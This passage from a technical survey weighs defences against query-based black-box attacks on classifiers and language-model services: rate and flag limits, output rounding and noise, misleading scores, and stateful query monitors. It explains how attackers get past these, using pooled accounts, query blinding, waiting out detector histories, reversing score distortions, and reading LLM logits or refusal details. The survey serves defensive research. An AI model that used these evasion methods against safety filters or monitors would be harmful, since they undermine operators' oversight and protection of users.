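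Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that well-funded organisations can obtain very large numbers of accounts. The company alleges that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in order to train their own models on the answers. According to Anthropic, resellers of access ran the networks of accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and replaced each account that the company banned.

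These figures give a sense of scale, although they are one company's account of its competitors and the alleged aim was to copy a model's abilities rather than find its errors. The exchanges average about 670 per account, so a limit of 100 a day would have delayed the operation by about a week if the accounts had shared the work equally. Under that limit, the network of 20,000 accounts could send two million queries a day and complete an attack of 10,000 queries in about seven minutes, provided that the attack could send many of them at once. A limit per account is no obstacle to an attacker of this kind, though it may seriously hinder an individual who has to register each account by hand.

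### Limits on flagged queries

An operator can also ration failures, as login systems do. Debenedetti and colleagues consider filters for content such as nudity or malware, and call a query flagged if the filter classifies it as the kind of content to be blocked. They propose measuring the attacker's cost as

Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, c₀ is the basic cost of each, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries and c_flagged is the extra cost of each of those. An ordinary upload costs next to nothing, but a few flagged ones can lead to the suspension of an account. According to the policy that Meta published in 2023, Facebook users lost the right to post for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. From such rules, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query costs the attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as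 an ordinary one.

"Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" reports that at least half of the queries in existing label-only attacks were flagged, and it redesigns several attacks to reduce the number. Many of these attacks repeatedly search the line between an allowed picture and a blocked one for the point where the classifier's decision changes. With 1,000 possible positions, binary search takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. An attacker who starts at the allowed end and moves one position at a time may need up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. The title refers to a puzzle with the same solution, in which someone with only one egg must find the highest floor from which it can fall without breaking.

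As a compromise, the attacker can use two flags, moving in steps of about 32 positions until the verdict changes and then searching the last interval one position at a time. This takes at most about 63 queries.

The table compares a limit of 100 queries per account per day with a limit of seven flags. The query counts come from tests on an ImageNet classifier, where a query counted as flagged if the classifier still gave the original label. The numbers of accounts are calculated for an attacker who wants to finish in one day.

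| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts at 100 queries each | Accounts at 7 flags each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 46 | 549 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 18 | 137 |
| HopSkipJump, redesigned | about 1.1 million | about 610 | about 11,300 | 88 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | 4 | 35 |
| RayS, redesigned | about 390 | about 103 | 4 | 15 |

The top three attacks had to keep the overall length of the change small, while the two versions of RayS had to keep the change to each colour value small, so rows can only be compared within each group.

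In four of the five rows, the limit on flags requires more accounts than the limit on all queries. The exception is the redesigned HopSkipJump, which avoids flags by making a very large number of harmless queries. If an operator imposes both limits, the attacker needs fewer accounts with the ordinary version, which takes 137. The redesigned RayS needs few queries of either kind, so 15 accounts are enough even under both limits.

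Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial nudity detector with 200 pictures. The original attack used 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the redesigned version used 311, 79 of them flagged. The changes to the pictures were noticeable but left the content recognisable. If the attacker abandons each account after seven flags, the original attack takes 25 accounts and the redesigned one takes 12. Under a limit of 100 queries a day, the original would take three and the redesigned one four.

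A limit on flags also restricts most honest users less, because they seldom upload anything that a filter should block. But a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless photographs would flag about ten in an album of 1,000, enough for a 30-day suspension under Meta's rules. The operator therefore has to keep false alarms rare or let users appeal.

Neither kind of limit stops an attacker who has a good surrogate. A transfer attack that works on the first attempt raises no flags. Cai and colleagues needed an average of three queries for their targeted attack on VGG-19, well below any limit customers would accept. For an undefended classifier, rate limits therefore fail the test about other sources of information.

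Rate limits help more when the target is adversarially trained. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates did much worse than the Square Attack against such targets, and a strict query limit would remove much of the Square Attack's advantage. But an attacker with a robust surrogate might lose very little, because one such surrogate nearly closed the gap against Swin-L.

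## Restricting what the target returns

An operator can make each reply less informative without limiting the number of queries. A classifier for 1,000 kinds of object computes 1,000 scores for every picture, and few customers want them all. The operator can drop most of the scores, round them, add noise to them or return only the label with the highest score.

### From full scores to a single label

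Returning only the top few scores does little to hinder an attacker who will accept any wrong label. This attacker follows the confidence in the correct label, which stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. The pixel program would therefore work unchanged against a service that returned one label and its score. The restriction is more of an obstacle to an attacker who wants a particular wrong label, because at first that label is missing from the reply. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a picture that already had the label they wanted.

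Rounding hides small improvements from the attacker. If a change lowers the confidence from 91.4% to 91.1% and the service reports whole percentages, the attacker sees 91% both times, and the pixel program discards a helpful change. The attacker can respond by changing more of the picture at once, until the reported number changes. The rounded number still changes dozens of times on the way from a confident answer to a wrong one, while a label changes only once, when the attack succeeds.

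Attacks need many more queries when the target returns no scores. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores almost never failed within the same limit. The gap may not last, since newer label-only attacks already need far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack did.

Published success rates are a poor guide to how much each restriction helps. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to services that return only the top label and its score. In tests that aimed for a specific wrong label, with up to 100,000 queries per image, their version clearly beat the previous best attack for this setting, by Ilyas and colleagues. But for most query budgets it did worse than SignFlip, which uses only labels.

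An attacker who receives a label and a score can ignore the score and run SignFlip, so returning the score can't make the target safer. The result means only that researchers haven't yet found a good way to use a single score in targeted attacks, and Suya and colleagues call for more work on this. An operator who read the same figures as safety ratings would wrongly conclude that returning a score protects a classifier better than withholding it.

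### Random noise

A service can still return confidence scores but add random noise to each one, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a change to the picture lowers the true confidence by half a point. An attacker who submits the picture once before the change and once after will see the reported confidence fall only 57% of the time.

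If the service draws fresh noise for each reply, the attacker can submit each picture 100 times and average the replies. Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging n replies divides the typical error by √n. With 100 replies the error is a tenth as large, and the attacker judges the change correctly 96% of the time, but each comparison takes 200 queries instead of two. The attacker may not need to average, because comparisons that are right 57% of the time still add up over a long search, much like the random guesses on the leaderboard.

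An operator can stop an attacker from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by computing it from the picture and a secret key, so that the same picture always gets the same reply. But the attacker can submit 100 versions of the picture that each differ in one barely visible colour value. Their true scores are almost equal and their noise is independent, so averaging their scores again reduces the noise. The operator could give similar pictures the same noise, but it would then cancel out whenever the attacker compared two of them.

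Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, added noise to the submitted picture instead of to the score. They tested eight attacks and reported that even a little noise neutralises most query-based black-box attacks. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied the same idea in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and considered such results too optimistic.

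Qin and colleagues found that the protection depends on how large the operator's noise is compared with the attacker's trial changes. Larger trial changes cause larger differences in the score, which stand out from the noise. When the noise and the trial changes were both 0.01, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the attack of Ilyas and colleagues almost always succeeded against a CIFAR-10 classifier. Attackers can't enlarge their trial changes indefinitely, because a slope measured over a long distance is a poor estimate of the slope nearby.

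The table shows how often three attacks against ResNet-50 on ImageNet failed within 10,000 queries. Qin and colleagues tuned the size of the attackers' trial changes and let the attackers average up to ten replies.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Ilyas and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Random noise | 73.0% | 24.5% | 61.2% | 10.1% |
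| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 65.1% | 15.9% |
| Both | 58.2% | 86.4% | 95.3% | 38.6% |

Noise alone lowered accuracy by about two percentage points and stopped only a tenth of the Square Attacks. It helped more when combined with adversarial training, partly because adversarially trained networks tolerate noise better, so Qin and colleagues could add two and a half times as much.

In a separate test on Inception v3, averaging ten replies cut the Square Attack's failure rate from 35% to 17% under the same query limit. The failure rate of the attack by Ilyas and colleagues rose from 76% to 78%, because averaging left fewer queries for new steps. Even with ten times as many queries, it fell only to 69%. But that attack's trial changes were a twentieth the size of the noise, so larger changes might have helped more than averaging did.

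Qin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the attack's error, and this limit grows with the ratio of the noise to the trial changes. An upper limit guarantees the attack a minimum level of effectiveness, but a defender needs a lower limit on the error. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) make this criticism in *Dashed Line Defense*, which proposes a different way of altering the scores.

### Misleading scores

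Several defences distort the margin, the gap between the scores of the top label and the runner-up. An attacker tries to bring the margin below zero, where the label changes. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, a defence from 2022, divides the possible margins into intervals and, within each one, reports larger margins for pictures closer to the boundary. An attacker who knows this can look for larger margins instead. A second version therefore makes the reported margin rise over some stretches and fall over others, to mislead attackers who search in either direction.

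Fu and colleagues defeated both versions with a small change to the Square Attack. After 23 steps without progress, the modified attack switched from looking for smaller margins to looking for larger ones, or back. On RegNet-Y, an ImageNet classifier, the change lowered accuracy under attack from 79.9% to 17.5% with the first version of the defence and from 61.7% to 41.5% with the second. The second version had been the leading defence that an operator could add without changing the classifier.

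In the replacement that Fu and colleagues propose, each interval consists of many narrow strips, which alternate between two formulas. Let b be the bottom of an interval, τ its length and r the distance of the true margin above b. The reported margin is

b + hτ + (1 − h)r in the high strips
b + hτ − hr in the low strips

where h is a number between 0 and 1. In the high strips, the reported margin falls as the true margin falls. In the low strips, it rises. The predicted label never changes.

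Fu and colleagues used τ = 6 and h = 0.3. With these settings, the service reports a true margin of 4.9 as 5.23 and a true margin of 4.7 as 0.39. An attack that moves from 4.9 to 4.7 therefore sees a huge improvement and accepts the new picture. If it then tries pictures with true margins of 4.0 and 2.0, the service reports 0.60 and 3.20, so the attack rejects both as worse. The service also reports more than 0.39 for every other positive margin below 4.7, so the attack is stuck unless a single change takes the true margin from 4.7 to below zero.

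The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, under whichever of four versions of the Square Attack lowered it the most. Each attack could use up to 2,500 queries and change each colour value by up to about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Classifier | No defence | Random noise | Adversarial Attack on Attackers, second version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
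| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 53.1% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 53.8% | 41.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 73.0% | 56.3% | 81.4% |

The last column is less impressive than it looks, because the version of the attack that did the most damage to Dashed Line Defense is weak in general. That version used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change for the worse to escape from traps. Against WideResNet-50 with no defence, it left accuracy at 58.1%, only 2.8 points lower than with the defence. An attack with a better way of escaping the traps could therefore do much more damage.

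An attacker who knows τ and h can reverse the distortion instead of having to escape the traps. In the lowest interval, reports of up to 1.8 always come from the low strips, and larger ones come from the high strips. A report of 0.39 must therefore come from a low strip, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.39) / 0.3 = 4.7. The attacker can correct every reply this way without extra queries and then run the ordinary Square Attack.

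Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell which kind of strip a picture falls in, but this is true only while τ and h are secret. An operator could treat them as a secret key, but every reply depends on them, so an attacker may be able to work them out from the replies. A known, reversible distortion removes no information from a score. To remove information, the operator has to report different scores as the same value, as rounding does.

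*Dashed Line Defense* also contains a theorem about a version that chooses between the two formulas at random, with probability p for the high one. If the picture starts with a margin of at least τ and no step changes the margin by ε or more, an attack that accepts only apparent improvements succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

even with unlimited queries. The brackets mean rounding down. For p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the limit is about 1 in 2,000.

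The theorem doesn't cover adaptive attackers, who can easily beat this version, as Fu and colleagues point out. The attacker repeats a query until both possible reports have appeared, then follows the larger one, which always falls with the true margin. Fu and colleagues say this takes five queries on average when p = 0.5, but it takes three, because the first reply shows one value and each further reply has an even chance of showing the other. Fu and colleagues chose the fixed strips as the default to prevent this kind of attack.

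*Counter-Samples* (Bokobza and Mirsky, 2024) proposes changing each queried picture before classifying it. The operator adds a little random noise, takes a few gradient steps that make the picture more typical of the class the network already assigns it, and returns the scores for the result. The operator has white-box access to the network and can take several steps away from the decision boundary for each step the attacker takes towards it. These steps also tend to move the picture to where the scores vary less, so the attacker has less of a slope to measure.

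The journal version, *Counter-Samples* (2025), reports that the defence raised the average failure rate of ten query attacks from 13% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 3.5% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10, while lowering accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one percentage point. But each query takes several extra passes through the network, and once a picture has crossed the boundary, the gradient steps reinforce the wrong label. Bokobza and Mirsky add the noise partly to push these pictures back across it. They report that the defence also resisted attacks designed to bypass it, but they have no proof that it would resist others.

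Neither Dashed Line Defense nor the random-noise defence addresses transfer attacks. Qin and colleagues exclude transfer attacks because they consider the target's training data hard to obtain, but Cai and colleagues fooled Google Cloud Vision using little more than public neural networks.

### A leaderboard with a proof

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism for contest leaderboards, where an attacker can combine the scores of random guesses into an inflated score. For each submission, the organiser takes three steps:

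1. Calculate its error rate on the leaderboard's hidden labels.
2. If this is lower than the contestant's best announced error rate by more than a margin η, announce it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, repeat the earlier figure.

Blum and Hardt judge a leaderboard by the largest gap that ever opens between the announced best error rate and the rate that the best submission so far would have on fresh examples. With k submissions and n hidden labels, an attacker can make this gap grow at least in proportion to

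√(k/n)

on an ordinary leaderboard. With the Ladder and a suitable η, the gap stays, with high probability, below a fixed multiple of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

whatever the contestants submit. Both results leave out constant factors, so they are best compared by how they grow. With 4,000 labels, going from 400 to 4,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by 3.2 and the second by only 1.05. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee a gap smaller than about √(log k / n).

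The proof counts the replies a contestant could receive, much as Głuch and Urbanke count the replies of a classifier. The announced error rate starts at 1 or less and falls by about η each time it changes, so it can change only about 1/η times. Every other submission gets the previous figure again. A list of the submissions that changed the figure, with the new figures, therefore describes the whole series of replies. With η = 0.01, the list takes at most about 1,900 bits for 1,000 submissions and 2,200 bits for 10,000. An ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 labels could convey up to 12 bits per submission, or 12,000 bits for 1,000 submissions and 120,000 for 10,000. With so little information, a contestant has only a limited number of possible next submissions, and it is unlikely that any of them fits the hidden labels much better than it fits fresh examples.

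In the leaderboard attack, a list of random guesses submitted to the Ladder reveals something only if it beats all the earlier ones. Among 400 lists, this happens about 6.6 times on average, even if the Ladder requires no minimum margin of improvement, whereas an ordinary leaderboard gives the attacker about 200 useful lists.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against an adapted version of the attack that kept only the lists that improved the announced score. The final score was no further from chance than the best score from the same number of random lists would be. The experiment used a variant of the Ladder that sets the margin with a statistical test, while the theorem covers only the version where η is fixed in advance.

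They also recalculated the leaderboard of a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. Among the top ten, only two submissions changed places on the final ranking and three on the public one. The differences were too small to be statistically significant, so the contestants' rankings would hardly have suffered.

Extra accounts weaken the Ladder when each account has its own record of past scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that with M accounts, the organiser needs on the order of M/ε³ labels to keep the error below ε. For a fixed number of labels, using 1,000 accounts instead of one therefore raises the error bound about tenfold. Blum and Hardt describe an alternative that keeps a record for each leaderboard rank instead of each team, so it doesn't depend on contestants having only one account.

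The Ladder works because contestants do not need most of the scores it withholds. They need to know where they stand, but they can test unsuccessful ideas on the organiser's published, labelled training examples. Under a standard computational hardness assumption, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² submissions when contestants adapt them to earlier scores. The Ladder avoids this limit by not scoring every submission.

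### What a language-model provider can withhold

The provider of a chat model can't withhold most of its answers in this way, because customers pay for them. Someone who asks for a translation can't use the best reply to an earlier request. The provider can withhold only what comes with an answer, such as token probabilities, the reasoning the model wrote first, or the reason for a refusal.

Token probabilities can reveal more than the provider intends. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used them to estimate the size of the internal vector from which OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo computes its scores. The model multiplies this vector by a fixed table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the vector has 4,096 entries, every set of scores is a combination of the same 4,096 basic patterns, however large the vocabulary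 is. An outsider can therefore find the vector's size by collecting sets of scores until new ones add no new patterns, then counting the patterns. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the size at about 4,096 and the cost of the queries at under $1,000.

The same regularity can expose other things that providers try to keep private, although the size of a vector doesn't show where a model fails. For *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), OpenAI allowed researchers to attempt an extraction attack on its production models. Finlayson and colleagues also describe how customers can check the scores for signs that the provider has changed the model, but customers lose this check if the provider hides the probabilities.

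If the model still chooses its words at random, a customer can estimate the hidden probabilities by repeating a request and counting how often each first word appears. After 100 repetitions, the estimate for a word with a probability of 30% is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and after 10,000 by about half a point. Rare words are much harder to measure, because a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 replies. Withholding probabilities therefore mainly hinders attacks that need to detect small increases in the probability of an unlikely answer.

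In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, attacks needed far fewer queries when the model's reasoning was visible, although the exact counts are doubtful. They write that services show reasoning and probabilities for transparency. Customers can also use the reasoning to check an answer. For GPT-4o mini and the OLMo 2 models, Kaneko and Baldwin obtained the reasoning by asking the model to think step by step. A provider can hide a separate record of the model's reasoning, but a customer who asks for an explanation still expects one in the answer.

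A detailed refusal helps both honest customers and attackers rephrase a request. If all refusals have the same wording, an attacker learns only that a request was blocked. One who starts afresh with each request then has no information to guide the next one, though repeated sampling still works. However, honest customers whose requests the service wrongly blocks also no longer learn what to change.

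### The difference that remains

A service that allows some requests and blocks others reveals at least that decision to anyone who can see the result. Each reply conveys one bit on average if the service blocks half of its requests, and 0.08 bits if it blocks 1%. An attacker can learn more than the average from each reply by choosing requests near the boundary between allowed and blocked, where either result is about equally likely. These replies are enough to find the weights of a linear spam filter or to run the Boundary Attack.

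The operator could try to hide that it blocked an answer by returning a harmless substitute. This works only on people who can't tell the substitute from what they wanted. An attacker who can reliably judge answers would notice the substitution and learn as much from it as from a refusal. An honest customer might act on the false answer.

Hiding the result is easier when the person who sends the query isn't the one who needs the answer. A spam filter sorts mail for the recipient, so its operator can discard a message without telling the sender. A spammer can still learn the result by opening an account with the same provider and sending test messages to it, if the filter treats that account like any other.

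## Monitoring sequences of queries

For each photograph, the pixel program typically submits more than 900 pictures, each differing from the previous one in only one or two colour values. Each looks like an ordinary photograph, so an operator who examines queries one at a time has little reason for suspicion. Viewed together, they would appear as hundreds of near-copies of one photograph, which few customers send. Stateful defences look for such patterns.

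Chen and colleagues give two reasons why an attacker's queries cluster. Each round changes the picture only slightly, and an attacker who receives only labels has to query many pictures close to the current one to learn how to change it next. Both reasons come from the attacker's dependence on feedback. A reply is informative mainly about similar pictures, so the attacker has to keep submitting similar ones.

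### One history per account

Chen and colleagues' detector stores each user's queries for a limited time. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar pictures in that user's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its history.

Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would be easy to defeat, because shifting a photograph slightly changes nearly every colour value. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a similarity encoder, a neural network that turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. Its training uses a picture and an altered copy, with encodings e₁ and e₂, and two unrelated pictures, with encodings e₃ and e₄. The training minimises

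‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

The first term pulls together the encodings of altered copies of the same picture, including rotated, shifted, cropped and brightened versions. The second term pushes the encodings of unrelated pictures apart until they are at least a distance m from each other.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if they arrived in random order. With 50,000 pictures, that is about 50 false alarms, and an honest customer would lose an account with each one. A customer with a shorter history would trigger fewer, because the nearest stored pictures would be less similar. A customer who uploads successive frames of a video could trigger many more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

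The table shows how many detections each attack triggered before it succeeded against a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. The attacker loses an account with each detection. All the attacks except the last aimed for a specific wrong label.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
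| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, with varied brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, with a learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Surrogate trained on nearby queries | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The detector must store 50 queries before it can flag anything, and it clears its history after each detection. It can therefore make at most one detection per 51 queries, and it reaches that rate against the first three attacks. Against them, the defence amounts to a limit of about 50 queries per account that applies only to people who send near-copies.

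In the third and fourth rows, the attacker knows about the detector and alters each query so that it looks unlike the others but should still receive the same label. Chen and colleagues call this query blinding. The most effective version they found altered queries with a neural network and raised the number of queries per account from about 51 to 138. The same attack triggered only 12 detections against a simpler detector that compared pixels, so it needed about eight times as many accounts against the encoder.

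Chen and colleagues also consider an attacker who uses a single account and is assumed to know which queries would trigger a detection. If the service stores queries for 100 hours, this attacker has to wait out that period 97 times, which takes more than a year. If the service stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push the old ones out with harmless queries. The attack then takes about 970,000 queries and costs about $1,500 at the price Google charged at the time, compared with $20 without the defence.

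### Comparing queries across accounts

An attacker with many accounts can divide one search among them, so that no single history contains enough similar pictures. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, responded by comparing each query with earlier queries from all users. A large service would need to make such comparisons very quickly, so their detector reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

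1. It rounds the colour values to coarse levels, 50 apart on the scale of 0 to 255, which removes most small changes.
2. It slides a window of 20 or 50 values along the picture and computes a hash at each position. A hash is a short code that changes completely if any value in the window changes. A secret number goes into the calculation, so the attacker can't compute the hashes.
3. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
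4. It flags the query if more than 25 of these hashes also occur in the fingerprint of any one earlier query.

Blacklight rejects the flagged query but leaves the account open, so a customer loses one answer to a false alarm, and an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts. With these settings, fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures triggered a false alarm.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four classifiers. It usually detected an attack within two to seven queries, but took 19 to 48 to detect the Boundary Attack. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

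On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged 69% of the Boundary Attack's queries and at least 96% of those from the other attacks. The detector of Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2%, and attackers who carried on after each detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. But that detector needs 51 queries for each detection, so it can't flag more than 2%. The test also assumed that new accounts are free, which removed the detector's only penalty, banning accounts. The comparison shows that banning accounts fails when accounts are free, but not that the earlier detector was poor at recognising attacks.

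The operator can't keep every fingerprint forever. If Blacklight deletes them daily, an attacker can stop at each rejection and resume the next day. The fastest of the five attacks still took 1,092 days on average and made 1,125 queries, about one a day.

The protection weakens when an attack needs few queries. To imitate more efficient attacks, Li and colleagues kept only ten evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight still detected at least 91% of the shortened attacks for three attack types, but only 48% for the Boundary Attack and 31% for the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues. It also missed 19% of simulated attacks that followed the exact gradient and needed about three queries.

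Li and colleagues call the similarity between queries an invariant of black-box attacks, because the final picture has to stay close to the original. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) state in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that this limit doesn't apply to the earlier queries. An attacker may learn about a photograph from queries that look quite different from it. The similarity is therefore a property of the attacks Li and colleagues tested, and a new attack may lack it.

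### Malware

Queries resemble each other less when the attacker can't make small changes. Many malware detectors describe a program as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it calls a particular system function. An attacker can only add or remove whole features, and the altered program must still work. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) found that 100 or fewer queries were usually enough to evade such detectors.

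The MalProtect defence combines several indicators. Some measure the distance between queries or count the features they share. Another uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary inputs, which makes larger errors on unusual ones. Each indicator gives a score between 0 and 1, and a small statistical model turns the scores into a decision. MalProtect keeps the last 10,000 queries, pooled across all users.

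Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs. Without a stateful defence, attackers who saw only the verdicts evaded the detectors more than 70% of the time on average. Three earlier kinds of stateful defence, including that of Chen and colleagues, still let more than 60% of attacks through in most cases. With MalProtect, the highest evasion rate was about 18%, rising to only about 20% when the attacker also had the detector's training data.

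The autoencoder's error had the most influence on MalProtect's decisions, while the similarity indicators mattered less. MalProtect therefore succeeds largely by detecting that the attacker's programs are unusual, rather than that they are near-copies of one another.

An attacker with full knowledge of MalProtect did not do significantly better, but Rashid and Such tried only one such strategy, on the two Android collections. They also trained the decision model on about 1,000 simulated situations that included their own attacks. A different kind of attack may produce scores the model has never seen, and they expect it may need regular maintenance.

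### Detection and false alarms

A detector that uses a looser threshold catches more attacks and also flags more honest customers. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to derive limits on this trade-off. Let H(x) be the encoding of a picture x, δ the attacker's random change, τ the threshold, and x₁ and x₂ two unrelated pictures. Then

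detection rate = P(‖H(x) − H(x + δ)‖ ≤ τ)
false-alarm rate = P(‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ τ)

Raising τ increases both. The second line gives the false-alarm rate for a single pair of pictures, but a service compares each query with every picture it has stored. If one unrelated pair in a million is close enough to trigger an alarm and the service stores a million pictures, a query from an honest user has about a 63% chance of a false alarm. Pooling the histories of all users therefore requires a much stricter threshold than keeping them separate.

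Hooda and colleagues begin with a toy detector. It rounds each of a picture's d numbers to the nearest whole number and flags a query if all the rounded numbers match those of an earlier query. The attacker adds a random change with standard deviation β to each number. Writing a for the false-alarm rate and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, they state that

detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(1/2β))ᵈ · (1 − a)

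The last step of the proof contains an error. The expression 2 − 2Φ(1/2β) is the probability that the change moves one number from the centre of its rounding interval to outside it. Raising this to the power d gives the probability that all d numbers leave their intervals. But the attacker escapes detection if only one does. The correct limit is

detection rate ≤ 1 − [1 − (2Φ(1/2β) − 1)ᵈ] · (1 − a)

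The published inequality is true but too weak to be useful. For a CIFAR-10 picture (d = 3,072), with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and β = 0.15, the corrected formula limits the detection rate to about 7%, while the published one allows nearly 100%. The corrected limit falls from 99.8% at β = 0.1 to 0.1% at β = 0.2. With 3,072 numbers in the picture, even a small chance of moving each one makes it almost certain that at least one moves.

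Their second theorem covers encoders that stretch every distance by a factor between K_L and K_U. With M as the average distance between natural pictures, it comes to

detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − a) )

This limit barely restricts the detector unless the attacker's changes are about as long as the distance between unrelated pictures. A random change with β = 0.01 to a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.55. In Chen and colleagues' data, the average distance from a training picture to even its 50 nearest neighbours was more than 5 for 99.9% of the pictures, so M must be greater than 5. The theorem therefore allows a detection rate of almost 100%. It starts to restrict the detector only when β exceeds about 0.09, a typical change of 23 on the scale of 0 to 255.

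The theorem's limit on detection also depends little on the false alarm rate a when a is small. Reducing a from 1% to 0.1% changes M / (1 − a) by less than 1%.

Hooda and colleagues provide better experimental evidence for the trade-off. They tested Blacklight and PIHA, another fingerprinting defence, on random samples of a million pictures from each of two collections. Whatever the threshold, catching more of the attacker's changes meant more false alarms. Larger changes made the trade-off worse, and on ImageNet both defences did poorly once β exceeded 0.01.

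An attacker can therefore evade detection by taking wider steps, but these can make the attack less effective. Hooda and colleagues found that gradients estimated from wider steps raised the classifier's loss less, as one would expect if the slope varies from place to place. Their theorem on this point doesn't hold. It implies that an estimate from 50 directions with β = 0.01 almost always has nearly the same length as the true gradient, but by the paper's own definition the estimate is only about 7% as long. Experiments by Chen and colleagues support the measurements, since the Boundary Attack no longer converged when they made its steps large enough to avoid detection.

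### Attacks designed to avoid detection

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against attackers who knew how it worked, and it resisted them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) later reported that adaptive attacks restored near-complete success against Blacklight and similar defences. *Adversarial Markov Games* (2023) called it inherently problematic to test defences against attackers who don't adapt, and showed that an attack can learn to avoid detection through trial and error.

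Designers responded by looking at more than pairs of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that legitimate queries sometimes resemble each other by chance, which causes false alarms in detectors that compare queries one by one. Its defence links similar queries into networks and judges a new query by the shape of the network it joins. Another defence, GWAD, examines how the differences between successive queries change. A third, AdvQDet, uses a large pretrained image encoder and usually raises its first alarm by the third query. The papers on all three defences reported that the 2023 attack never succeeded against them.

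Ali and colleagues tested these claims and found all three defences vulnerable. AdvQDet was the most resistant, but an attack designed to evade its detector succeeded on 39% of images when it could change each colour value by up to about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255. When the limit was about 23 and the attack could restart up to 22 times, it succeeded on 75.5%.

Earlier tests did not let attackers start again after being detected, although real services do. *Query Provenance Analysis* clears its records every 24 hours, so an attacker can stop when detected and try again the next day with different random choices. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries once a day has a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 days. A defence that stops nine attacks in ten may therefore only delay a patient attacker by a few weeks.

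AdvQDet's published evaluation also leaves out false alarms. These matter more than usual because AdvQDet responds to a flagged query with the stored answer to the most similar earlier query. This denies an attacker fresh feedback, but an honest customer could receive the label of somebody else's picture. Ali and colleagues recommend that designers always report false alarms and test fresh starts, several limits on the size of the change, and attacks aimed at the detector itself. They also recommend tests that limit the change to each colour value, because robustness is generally harder to achieve under that limit than under a limit on the change's overall length.

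Ali and colleagues report that attack success fell by up to 26.5% when the service combined monitoring with randomly cropping and resizing each picture before classifying it. The two defences plausibly support each other because cropping, like random noise, makes individual replies less reliable. The attacker then has to average more replies, and the extra queries give the detector more to find. But an attacker may find a way to adapt to the combination too.

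### Accounts on language-model services

Users can ask a language model for the same thing in entirely different words, so similarity between requests is harder to measure than similarity between pictures. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues left text and other kinds of data to later research. Many language-model services run safety classifiers that flag suspicious requests or answers. They can also track these flags, because an attacker searching for a way past a classifier usually triggers it many times.

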